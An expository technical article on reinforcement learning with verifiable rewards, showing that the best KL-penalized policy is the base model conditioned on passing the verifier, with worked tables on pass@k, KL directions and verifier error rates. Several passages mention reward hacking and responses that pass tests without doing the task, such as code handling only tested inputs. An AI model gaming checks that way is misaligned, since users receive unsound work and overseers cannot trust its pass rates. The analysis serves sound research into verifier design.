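# Binary-reward alignment as conditioning a base model on success

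## Language models, success checks and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. The model writes a response to a prompt, the program returns 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make passing responses more likely. Many versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mathematics and programming are the usual subjects because answers there are easy to check, but the same formalism covers alignment wherever someone can express the desired behaviour as a yes-or-no test.

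When the penalty is weak, the best model this training can produce is close to the starting model with its failed responses removed and its successful ones in their original proportions. It may therefore be possible to skip the training and sample from this distribution directly. Stating these claims exactly requires a few definitions from probability.

### A model as a distribution over responses

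A language model works on tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

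To generate a response, software draws the first token from its distribution, then the second given the first, and so on until it draws a special end token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that drawing one token at a time in this way yields an exact draw from the distribution over whole responses. This differs from always taking the most probable token. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at each of seven steps, the sequence of those tokens has probability $0.45^7 \approx 0.0037$, or about one draw in 270.

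Sampling software often adjusts the token probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature sharpens or flattens them, and nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Either one changes the distribution over responses, so that distribution depends on the sampling settings as well as the network.

The *base model*, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the language model before the method under discussion is applied to it. Papers also call it the reference model. It may already have been trained extensively on the task at hand.

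### Verifiers

A *verifier* is a function $v(x, y)$ that returns 1 if it accepts the complete response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise.

In mathematics, the check usually compares final answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek had its model put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues write the same check as a formula in which the reward is 1 if the extracted answer equals the reference answer, regardless of the reasoning before it.

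For code, the verifier runs unit tests and accepts a program that passes all of them. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each.

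Formal proof gives the strictest check of the three. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing proofs that the software then checks step by step. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) run the last block of Lean code in a response and assign 1 if Lean accepts the proof. The other two checks can accept flawed work, because an answer check covers only the final answer and a test suite covers only some inputs.

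RLVR differs from the older reinforcement learning from human feedback in where the reward comes from. *CLIPO* (2026) explains that the older method uses a learned reward model, a network trained to score responses, while RLVR uses tests or equivalence checkers. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task. In practice, reward functions are not always purely binary. DeepSeek added a second reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the right tags.

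The theory assumes a simpler case. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) lists typical assumptions: the verdict is deterministic, each prompt has both correct and incorrect responses, and the base model gives every response a positive probability.

### Success probability and pass@k

The *success probability* $p$ is the chance that the verifier accepts one response sampled from the base model for a given prompt. It depends on the prompt as well as the model. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems for which the same 12-billion-parameter Codex model had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

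A small $p$ matters less if the model can try many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For independent samples on a single problem, it equals $1 - (1-p)^k$, which is about 39 percent when $p = 0.005$ and $k = 100$. Benchmarks report the average over problems. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100.

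Estimating pass@k takes some care, since nobody knows $p$ exactly. Plugging an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random subset of $k$ samples contains a correct one. Suppose one sample in 200 passes. A random half of the samples includes it half the time, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.5, where the plug-in formula gives 0.39.

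Pass@1 is the success probability averaged over problems. Pass@k for large $k$ measures how many problems the model can solve within $k$ attempts. Users benefit fully from those extra attempts only if someone can pick out the correct one, which is trivial when the verifier is available at that point. Otherwise, pass@k is only an upper limit on what a user would get.

### The penalized objective

Write $\pi$ for the model in training, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy. For one prompt, the standard objective is

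$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

and training maximizes its average over prompts. With a 0/1 reward the first term is simply the chance that a response from $\pi$ passes. The second term charges for distance from the base model, where distance means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

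$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution. The logarithm is natural. The penalty acts as a deduction from the reward for each response. If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the base model does, the deduction is $\beta \log 10 \approx 2.3\beta$. The *KL strength* $\beta$ scales the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy differ more from the base model.

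Shah and colleagues list the usual reasons for the KL penalty: it counters drift away from normal language, exploitation of flaws in the reward, and forgetting of earlier skills. Policies that earn similar rewards can also differ in how far they move from the base model. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with four algorithms. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 62.8 percent to between 73.2 and 76.2 percent, while the measured KL divergence from the base model ranged from 0.078 to 0.172. The most accurate of the four policies was also the closest to the base model.

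Many training runs do not follow the formula closely. DeepSeek used a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets $\beta = 0$, following other recent work, and Kruszewski and colleagues do the same by default in their experiments. Programs that do include the penalty cannot compute it exactly, because the sum runs over every possible response, so they estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues show that some popular ways of inserting the estimate produce biased gradients, so training does not quite optimize $J$.

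### The two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and much of the argument about RLVR turns on this. Take a target $P$ that splits evenly between two correct solutions, A and B, and a model $Q$ that produces A 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = 0.5 \log\tfrac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \log\tfrac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = 0.99 \log\tfrac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \log\tfrac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

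If $Q$ drops B altogether, the first number becomes infinite, while the second rises only to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. This happens because each sum is an average under the distribution written first. B carries half the weight in the first sum, where the average is under the target, but little or none in the second, where it is under the model.

The *forward* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, has the target $P$ first and the model $Q$ second. Researchers call it mass-covering because a model that minimizes it has to put some probability everywhere the target does. The *reverse* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, has the model first. It is usually called mode-seeking because a model can keep it fairly low by concentrating its probability on one region of the target. The penalty in $J$ has the policy first and the base model second, so it is a reverse KL.

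The labels make it easy to overstate the difference between the two directions. The reverse KL still penalizes a model that collapses to a single mode. In the example, the penalty is 0.69, because the probability the model took from B had to go to A. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, says that a policy can collapse this way "without penalty", but that is true only of each abandoned outcome taken alone, whose term in the sum is zero. Both directions also have the same minimum, at $Q = P$. The choice between them matters when the model cannot match the target exactly or has not yet done so, which is the normal situation for a neural network.

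A second measure of distance avoids the asymmetry. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

and it lies between 0 and 1. It equals the largest gap between $P$ and $Q$ in the probability of any event whatever, which makes it easy to interpret: at a distance of 0.05, no statement about the response can differ in probability by more than five percentage points. For A and B above it is 0.49. Pinsker's inequality ties the two measures together, $\mathrm{TV} \leq \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ for either direction of KL, so a small divergence guarantees a small distance. The converse fails, as total variation stays finite even where KL is infinite.

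### Conditioning on success

Conditioning a distribution on an event sets the probability of everything outside the event to zero and scales up the rest until it sums to 1. The *success-conditioned model* is the base model conditioned on acceptance by the verifier. It gives each accepted response probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/p$ and each rejected response probability zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works through a toy case with five possible responses, three of them correct. The last two columns show policies that the paper compares with the conditioned model; the names "leaky" and "lopsided" are added here.

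| Response | Verifier | Base model | Conditioned on success | Leaky policy | Lopsided policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.186 | 0.05 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.409 | 0.05 |
| $y_3$ | 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.335 | 0.88 |
| $y_4$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.01 |
| $y_5$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| Chance of passing | | 0.50 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TV from conditioned model | | 0.50 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

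Here $p = 0.5$, so conditioning doubles the probability of each accepted response. The second response is 2.2 times as likely as the first both before and after conditioning.

The lopsided policy is 98 percent accurate and the leaky one 93 percent. However, the lopsided policy is further from the conditioned model than the untrained base model is, because it puts nearly all its probability on one of three good responses. A high pass rate is therefore no evidence that a method samples from the conditioned model, and a method that comes close to doing so can still score lower on a benchmark than one that does not.

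The KL divergence of the conditioned model from the base model is $-\log p$, which is 0.69 in the table. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because the base model gives some probability to responses that the conditioned model rules out. For the Codex problem with $p = 0.005$, $-\log p$ is 5.3. At DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty for moving all the way to the conditioned model would be about 0.005, against a gain in reward of 0.995. A penalty this small barely restrains the pursuit of reward. But every policy that always passes gets a perfect reward, including one that always outputs $y_1$, so only the penalty distinguishes between them.

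The obvious way to sample from the conditioned model is to draw responses from the base model until the verifier accepts one. This method is exact, but it takes $1/p$ attempts on average, which is two in the toy case and 200 for the hard Codex problem. Each attempt is a complete response that the verifier must check. Which policy maximizes $J$ when the reward can only be 0 or 1, and can one sample from that policy without retraining the model or discarding most of the generated responses?

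## Why the best KL-penalized policy is the base model conditioned on success

For any reward, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is the base model with the probability of each response multiplied by an exponential of its reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, this policy is a mixture of the base model conditioned on success and the base model conditioned on failure, and the share of failures vanishes as the KL strength $\beta$ goes to zero.

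### The optimum for any reward

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Let $r(y)$ be any reward with an upper bound. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward fits inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

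This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and leaves a constant behind:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. It is zero at $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers $J$ for every other policy, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is $\beta \log Z$. This argument is standard; *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) and Dymetman both give it in nearly this form. The identity also applies to suboptimal policies. Of any two policies, the one with the higher $J$ has the smaller reverse KL to $\pi^*$, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same task as matching $\pi^*$.

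### Putting in a reward of 0 or 1

With a verifier as the reward, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for an accepted response and 1 for a rejected one. The base model gives the accepted responses a total probability of $p$, so $Z = 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$. Every accepted response gains the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, and every rejected response shrinks by the same factor, $1/Z$. Neither changes any ratio within its group. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ for the success-conditioned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-}$ for the base model conditioned on failure. Then

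$$\pi^* = p^*\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{+} + (1 - p^*)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{-}, \qquad p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

The formula for $p^*$ is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{logit}(p^*) = \mathrm{logit}(p) + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as a theorem that this shift occurs and leaves both conditional distributions unchanged.

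Suppose the base model passes with probability 0.2, through three accepted responses with probabilities 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. The optimal policies are then:

| | Base model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | Limit $\beta \to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First accepted response | 0.12 | 0.243 | 0.389 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| Second accepted response | 0.06 | 0.121 | 0.195 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| Third accepted response | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
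| All rejected responses | 0.80 | 0.595 | 0.351 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Chance of passing | 0.20 | 0.405 | 0.649 | 0.9998 | 1 |

The accepted responses stand in the ratio 6:3:1 in every column.

A second derivation makes it clearer why $\beta$ has no influence on that ratio. Take a policy that passes with probability $s$, and split it into its accepted part $\pi^+$ and its rejected part $\pi^-$. Its divergence from the base model splits too:

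$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(s\|p) + s\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi_{\text{ref}}^+) + (1-s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\pi_{\text{ref}}^-),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(s\|p)$ compares two coins that land on "pass" with probabilities $s$ and $p$. The reward depends on $s$ alone. Shifting probability from one accepted response to another adds to the penalty and earns nothing, so the best policy leaves both groups as they are in the base model. It only has to choose $s$ to maximize $s - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s\|p)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives the logit shift.

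The same reasoning applies to any objective that rewards only the chance of passing. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) replaces the expected reward with pass@k and again finds a mixture of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^+$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}^-$, with a different weight. For $p = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $k = 8$, its equation gives a pass rate of $p^* \approx 0.45$, compared with 0.9998 under the ordinary objective. At 0.45, at least one of eight attempts passes about 99 percent of the time, so a higher pass rate would add little. Only the weight differs between the two objectives, so in the ideal case training for pass@k does not spread probability more evenly over the correct solutions to a prompt.

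### How small $\beta$ has to be

At any fixed $\beta > 0$, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ only approximates the success-conditioned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}^+$, because it still fails with probability $1 - p^*$. The total variation distance between the two is exactly $1 - p^*$, and the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+\|\pi^*)$, is exactly $-\log p^*$. Both go to zero as $\beta \to 0$. Kruszewski and colleagues proved as a lemma that $\pi^*$ converges to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^+$, and Dymetman added the convergence in forward KL. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}^+)$, stays infinite for every positive $\beta$, as it is for the base model.

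For a given prompt, the convergence is fast, since the remaining chance of failure is at most $\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-1/\beta}$. But the convergence also depends heavily on $p$. If the base model succeeds on a prompt once in a million attempts, then setting $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000, which raises $p^*$ only to about 0.02. Matching the conditioned model exactly would incur a penalty of $-\beta \log p = 1.38$, which is more than the maximum reward of 1.

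Even on an easier prompt, the success-conditioned model can score poorly on the objective. For $p = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy has $J = 0.412$, the base model has 0.200, and the success-conditioned model has 0.195.

A prompt reaches $p^* = 0.5$ when $p$ is about $e^{-1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is 4.5 in 100,000. At the coefficient of 0.001 that DeepSeek used, it is about $10^{-434}$, so for practical purposes the optimum there is the conditioned model on every prompt that the base model can solve at all. The logit formula also works in the other direction. To reach a target pass rate $\mu$, set

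$$\beta = \frac{1}{\mathrm{logit}(\mu) - \mathrm{logit}(p)}.$$

A pass rate of 99 percent requires $\beta \approx 0.17$ when $p = 0.2$ and $\beta \approx 0.054$ when $p$ is one in a million. Dymetman recommends specifying $\mu$ instead of $\beta$ because $\mu$ is easier to interpret.

One way to make the conditioning exact at a fixed $\beta$ is to lower the reward for failure toward minus infinity. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the normalizing constant for any two reward values, $r_-$ for failure and $r_+$ for success. It follows that the logit shift is $(r_+ - r_-)/\beta$, so only the gap between the rewards matters. For example, rewards of $-1$ and $+1$ have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1 with half the KL strength. As $r_-$ goes to minus infinity, the weight of every failed response goes to zero, and $\pi^*$ becomes the success-conditioned model for any value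 of $\beta$. A training program cannot average over infinite penalties, but discarding failed responses during sampling has the same effect as an infinite penalty.

Changing the penalty can also make the success-conditioned model exactly optimal. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proposes penalizing only divergence among accepted responses, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+\|\pi^+)$, and not changes in the total chance of passing. The best policy is then the success-conditioned model for every $\beta > 0$. Reversing the ordinary penalty to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ does not have this effect. The optimum is still a mixture of the base model conditioned on success and the base model conditioned on failure, and at $p = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ its chance of passing is 0.92, compared with 0.9998 under the usual penalty.

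### The closest policy that always passes

Many policies pass every time. The success-conditioned model is the one that departs least from the base model, and the proof takes one line. Let $q$ be any policy that produces only accepted responses. On those responses $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = p\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^+(y)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^+(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_{\text{ref}}^+) - \log p.$$

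The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}^+$. A policy that always passes therefore has a KL divergence from the base model of at least $-\log p$, and only the conditioned model attains this minimum. In the example with $p = 0.2$, the conditioned model's divergence is 1.61. The divergence is 1.85 for a policy that chooses evenly among the three accepted responses, 2.12 for one that always gives the first response, and 3.91 for one that always gives the third.

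All four of these policies earn a reward of 1, so they tie when $\beta$ is exactly zero. If the verifier accepts at least two responses, infinitely many policies tie, so there is no unique optimum. Any positive $\beta$ breaks the tie in favour of the conditioned model. Its lead over the policy that always gives the first response is $0.51\beta$, which is only about 0.0005 at $\beta = 0.001$. Dymetman points out that the conditioned model beats any given competitor for all sufficiently small positive $\beta$, but that setting $\beta$ to zero before comparing them erases the difference.

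*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that maximizing reward without a penalty inevitably collapses a language model onto its highest-reward output. This is true when a single response has the highest reward. With a binary reward and several accepted responses, a policy that always gives the same accepted response earns no more than one that varies among them, so which policy a training run ends up with depends on the algorithm.

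### Prompts the base model always or never solves

The formulas above assume that $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Matrenok and colleagues work out the two boundary cases. If $p = 1$, every response the base model can produce passes, so the reward is constant. The best policy is then the base model, which is also the success-conditioned model.

If $p = 0$, a policy can earn reward only by producing responses that the base model gives zero probability, and any such response makes the KL penalty infinite. The best policy is again the base model, which always fails. The success-conditioned model is undefined because its definition divides by $p$. Giving failure a reward of minus infinity does not help, because every policy then has an objective of minus infinity.

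A language model that samples from its full token distribution gives every finite response some probability, so its success probability $p$ on a prompt is exactly zero only if the verifier accepts nothing. Nucleus sampling can also make $p$ zero by cutting off tokens that every correct response needs. In practice, a very small $p$ is hard to distinguish from zero. The training method of Brantley and colleagues first estimates each prompt's optimal value $\beta \log Z$ from eight base-model responses, and their pseudocode optionally removes prompts on which all the responses were wrong. Their guarantees also require $p$ to be bounded away from zero.

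The boundary between having no correct responses and having one becomes sharper as $\beta$ shrinks. With no correct response among the eight, the estimated value is 0. With one, it is about 0.29 at the $\beta = 0.5$ used for this step, but it would be 0.998 at the $\beta = 0.001$ used for training.

### Graded rewards

The result is special to rewards with two values. For a general reward, the ratio of two responses under the optimal policy is

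$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\; e^{(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta},$$

and the exponential is 1 only when the two rewards are equal. Suppose a grader gives the three good responses from the example 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in place of a uniform 1, and still gives the failures 0. At $\beta = 1$ the first response remains the most probable. At $\beta = 0.1$ the three have probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so the second leads. At $\beta = 0.05$ they have 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, and in the limit the third takes everything, although the base model considered it the least likely of the three. With a graded reward, $\beta$ controls which good responses the policy favours as well as how often it succeeds, and a small $\beta$ makes the optimal policy itself collapse.

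As $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches the base model conditioned on earning the maximum reward. With a binary reward, all successes tie for the maximum, so the limit is the base model conditioned on success. DeepSeek adds an accuracy reward and a format reward for a total of 0, 1 or 2, so its limit is the base model conditioned on a correct answer in the right format, if such a response exists.

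### Conditioning as Bayesian inference

The word "conditioning" suggests Bayes' rule, and Korbak and colleagues make the connection explicit. They treat the base model as a prior over responses and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as evidence, so that $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Their derivation introduces a binary variable $O$, with $P(O = 1 \mid y) = e^{r(y)}$ when $\beta = 1$, and conditions on $O = 1$. For this to be a probability the reward must never be positive, which rules out a reward of 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward solves the problem without changing the optimal policy. For general $\beta$ the evidence is then

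$$P(O = 1 \mid y) = e^{(v(y) - 1)/\beta} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier accepts } y, \\ e^{-1/\beta} & \text{if it rejects } y. \end{cases}$$

So even at a fixed $\beta$ the optimum is an exact posterior, but it conditions on an unreliable pass signal that also appears for a failed response with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$. That probability is 0.135 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.000045 at $\beta = 0.1$. This explains the result for the one-in-a-million prompt. When failures outnumber successes a million to one, a false alarm rate of 0.000045 still gives about 45 failures that pass for every success.

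We can sample exactly from $\pi^*$ by drawing responses from the base model until we accept one. We always accept a response that passes, and we accept one that fails with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$.

In this view, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is variational inference, which fits a model to a posterior by minimizing the reverse KL. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of target distribution from the method of approximating it, and note that each can go wrong independently. Sampling at generation time, most simply by discarding failures, is another way to approximate the same posterior. Korbak and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor formal framework for fine-tuning language models, partly because methods that minimize other divergences have succeeded. The derivation alone does not establish this conclusion, since the two descriptions are equivalent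 for this objective. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, but when the reward is binary, the logit formula provides a way to choose $\beta$.

The idea predates its use on language models. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) showed that a generalized form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference when actions have deterministic effects, and to variational inference when they do not. Writing text is the deterministic case, because adding a token to a prefix has only one possible result. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces the approach to Todorov's 2009 work on optimal control. It also criticizes Levine's version as an account of reinforcement learning in general, where the learner must control an unknown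 system.

The conditioned model entered this literature through work that used no reward and no $\beta$. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, looked among the distributions that satisfy given constraints, such as every text being about sports, for the one closest to a pretrained model. When every text must meet the constraints, the solution is the base model times a 0/1 indicator, rescaled to sum to 1. The one-line proof above is a special case of what they call the Pythagorean identity. The limit lemma of Kruszewski and colleagues connects this work to the penalized objective by showing that the objective's optimum converges to the same filtered distribution. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extends this interpretation to alignment as a whole, treating it as conditioning a prior model on evidence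 about what people want.

### What the result assumes

The verifier has to be right because the derivation treats every accepted response as a success, even a flawed one. If the third response in the example has a flaw that the verifier misses, conditioning raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.1, along with those of the other accepted responses.

A less visible assumption is that the policy can be any distribution. A real network covers only a restricted family, and its softmax output layer never gives a token zero probability, so it cannot equal the success-conditioned model. The best policy in a restricted family is the one closest to $\pi^*$ in reverse KL, which may be far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}^+$. In Dymetman's toy case from the previous section, suppose that the only policies available are the leaky one and the lopsided one, which is more accurate but much further from the conditioned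 model. The leaky policy has the higher $J$ when $\beta$ is above about 0.064, and the lopsided one has the higher $J$ below that. Lowering $\beta$ past this threshold therefore brings $\pi^*$ closer to the conditioned model but makes the best available policy a worse approximation to it.

The KL strength must be small compared with $1/(-\log p)$, and the base model in the penalty must stay fixed. Some training programs, such as DeepSeek's, instead keep resetting the reference to the latest policy. After $m$ rounds that each reach their optimum, the logit of the success probability has risen by $m/\beta$, as it would with a KL strength of $\beta/m$ from the start. In the ideal case, the resets don't change the relative probabilities of accepted responses, but any distortion from an imperfect round becomes part of the next reference.

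Finally, the derivation treats each prompt separately. This is valid if the policy can choose its distribution for one prompt without affecting any other, because the average of $J$ over prompts then splits into independent problems. But a network shares its parameters across prompts, so an update that helps on one can hurt another. Even if prompts were independent, a single $\beta$ would condition the policy on success to very different degrees on different prompts. On a prompt as hard as the one-in-a-million example, the optimal policy can still mostly sample from the base model's failures.

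## What the success check accepts, what it misses and when it is available

The verifier's designer wants a valid argument or a program that works, but conditioning uses only the verdict, so it delivers the intended property only to the extent that the verdict agrees with it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about language models in general, which it treats as predictors of what a camera or a website will show. One can condition such a model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, which the paper calls an observation conditional, but not on the diamond being there.

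### Four kinds of response

A response can reach the right answer by sound reasoning, or it can get there through a lucky guess or errors that cancel. It can also pass without doing the task at all, for instance when a program handles only the inputs in the tests. And a correct response can fail, because the checker does not recognize the form of the answer or a test demands a detail that the prompt never mentioned. Suppose a base model has these probabilities on one prompt:

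| Kind of response | Verdict | Base model | Conditioned on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 1 | 0.04 | 0.571 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning or luck | 1 | 0.02 | 0.286 |
| Passes without doing the task | 1 | 0.01 | 0.143 |
| Correct, but the verifier rejects it | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ordinary failure | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

With $p = 0.07$, conditioning makes all three accepted kinds of response about 14 times as likely, so sound solutions are still only twice as common as flawed ones. Correct responses that the verifier rejects now have probability zero.

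Whether the second row counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. Someone who needs only a number loses nothing if the reasoning behind it is bad, but bad reasoning is a problem for someone who wants to learn from the solution or train a model on it.

### Bayes' rule on hard prompts

Let $g$ be the chance that the base model produces a sound solution, $t$ the share of sound solutions that the verifier accepts (its true positive rate), and $f$ the share of everything else that it accepts (its false positive rate). Then $p = gt + (1-g)f$, and by Bayes' rule the share of accepted responses that are sound, called the verifier's precision, is

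$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{g\,t}{g\,t + (1-g)\,f}.$$

If $g = 0.001$, $t = 1$ and $f = 0.01$, then out of 100,000 responses, 100 sound ones and 999 unsound ones pass. Only about 9 percent of the accepted responses are sound, even though the verifier accepts only 1 percent of the unsound ones. The table shows results for the same verifier on prompts of varying difficulty.

| Chance of a sound solution, $g$ | Sound share of accepted responses | Average attempts per acceptance |
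|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.001 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 99 |

The verifier multiplies the odds of a sound solution by $t/f$, which is 100 here, but those odds start very low on a hard prompt. For 99 percent of accepted responses to be sound at $g = 0.001$, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The problem is hard to detect from the pass rate, which never drops below 1 percent however hard the prompt is.

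The KL penalty makes this worse. In the example, the base model conditioned on acceptance has a KL divergence of 4.5 from the base model, while the base model conditioned on soundness has 6.9. Both always pass, so the penalized objective is higher for the first, even though 91 percent of its responses are unsound. The previous section showed that at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy rarely passes on a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the verifier also accepts 1 percent of bad responses, the optimal policy passes 99.6 percent of the time, but only about one in 10,000 of its responses is sound.

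False negatives do less damage than false positives. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, note that one can generate more samples until the verifier accepts a correct one. This works if the verifier has no false positives. If it has some, rejecting half of the sound solutions in the example lowers the sound share of accepted solutions from 9.1 to 4.8 percent. False negatives also change which correct solutions appear, since conditioning removes any style of solution that the verifier never accepts.

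### The ceiling on repeated sampling

Stroebl and colleagues wrote mainly about false positives. They used HumanEval's original unit tests as the verifier, then ran the passing programs on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed HumanEval+, and many of these models could not have matched a single GPT-4o attempt, however many times they retried. They also found that when a wrong program carries a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

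Their models are old now, but the ceiling itself is a matter of arithmetic, and later work has made it precise. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that someone who draws $N$ responses and submits a random accepted one succeeds with probability

$$\frac{g\,t}{p}\,\big(1 - (1-p)^N\big).$$

The second factor approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the product approaches the precision. In the example with $g = 0.001$, a thousand samples contain at least one sound solution 63 percent of the time, but the submitted response is sound only 9 percent of the time.

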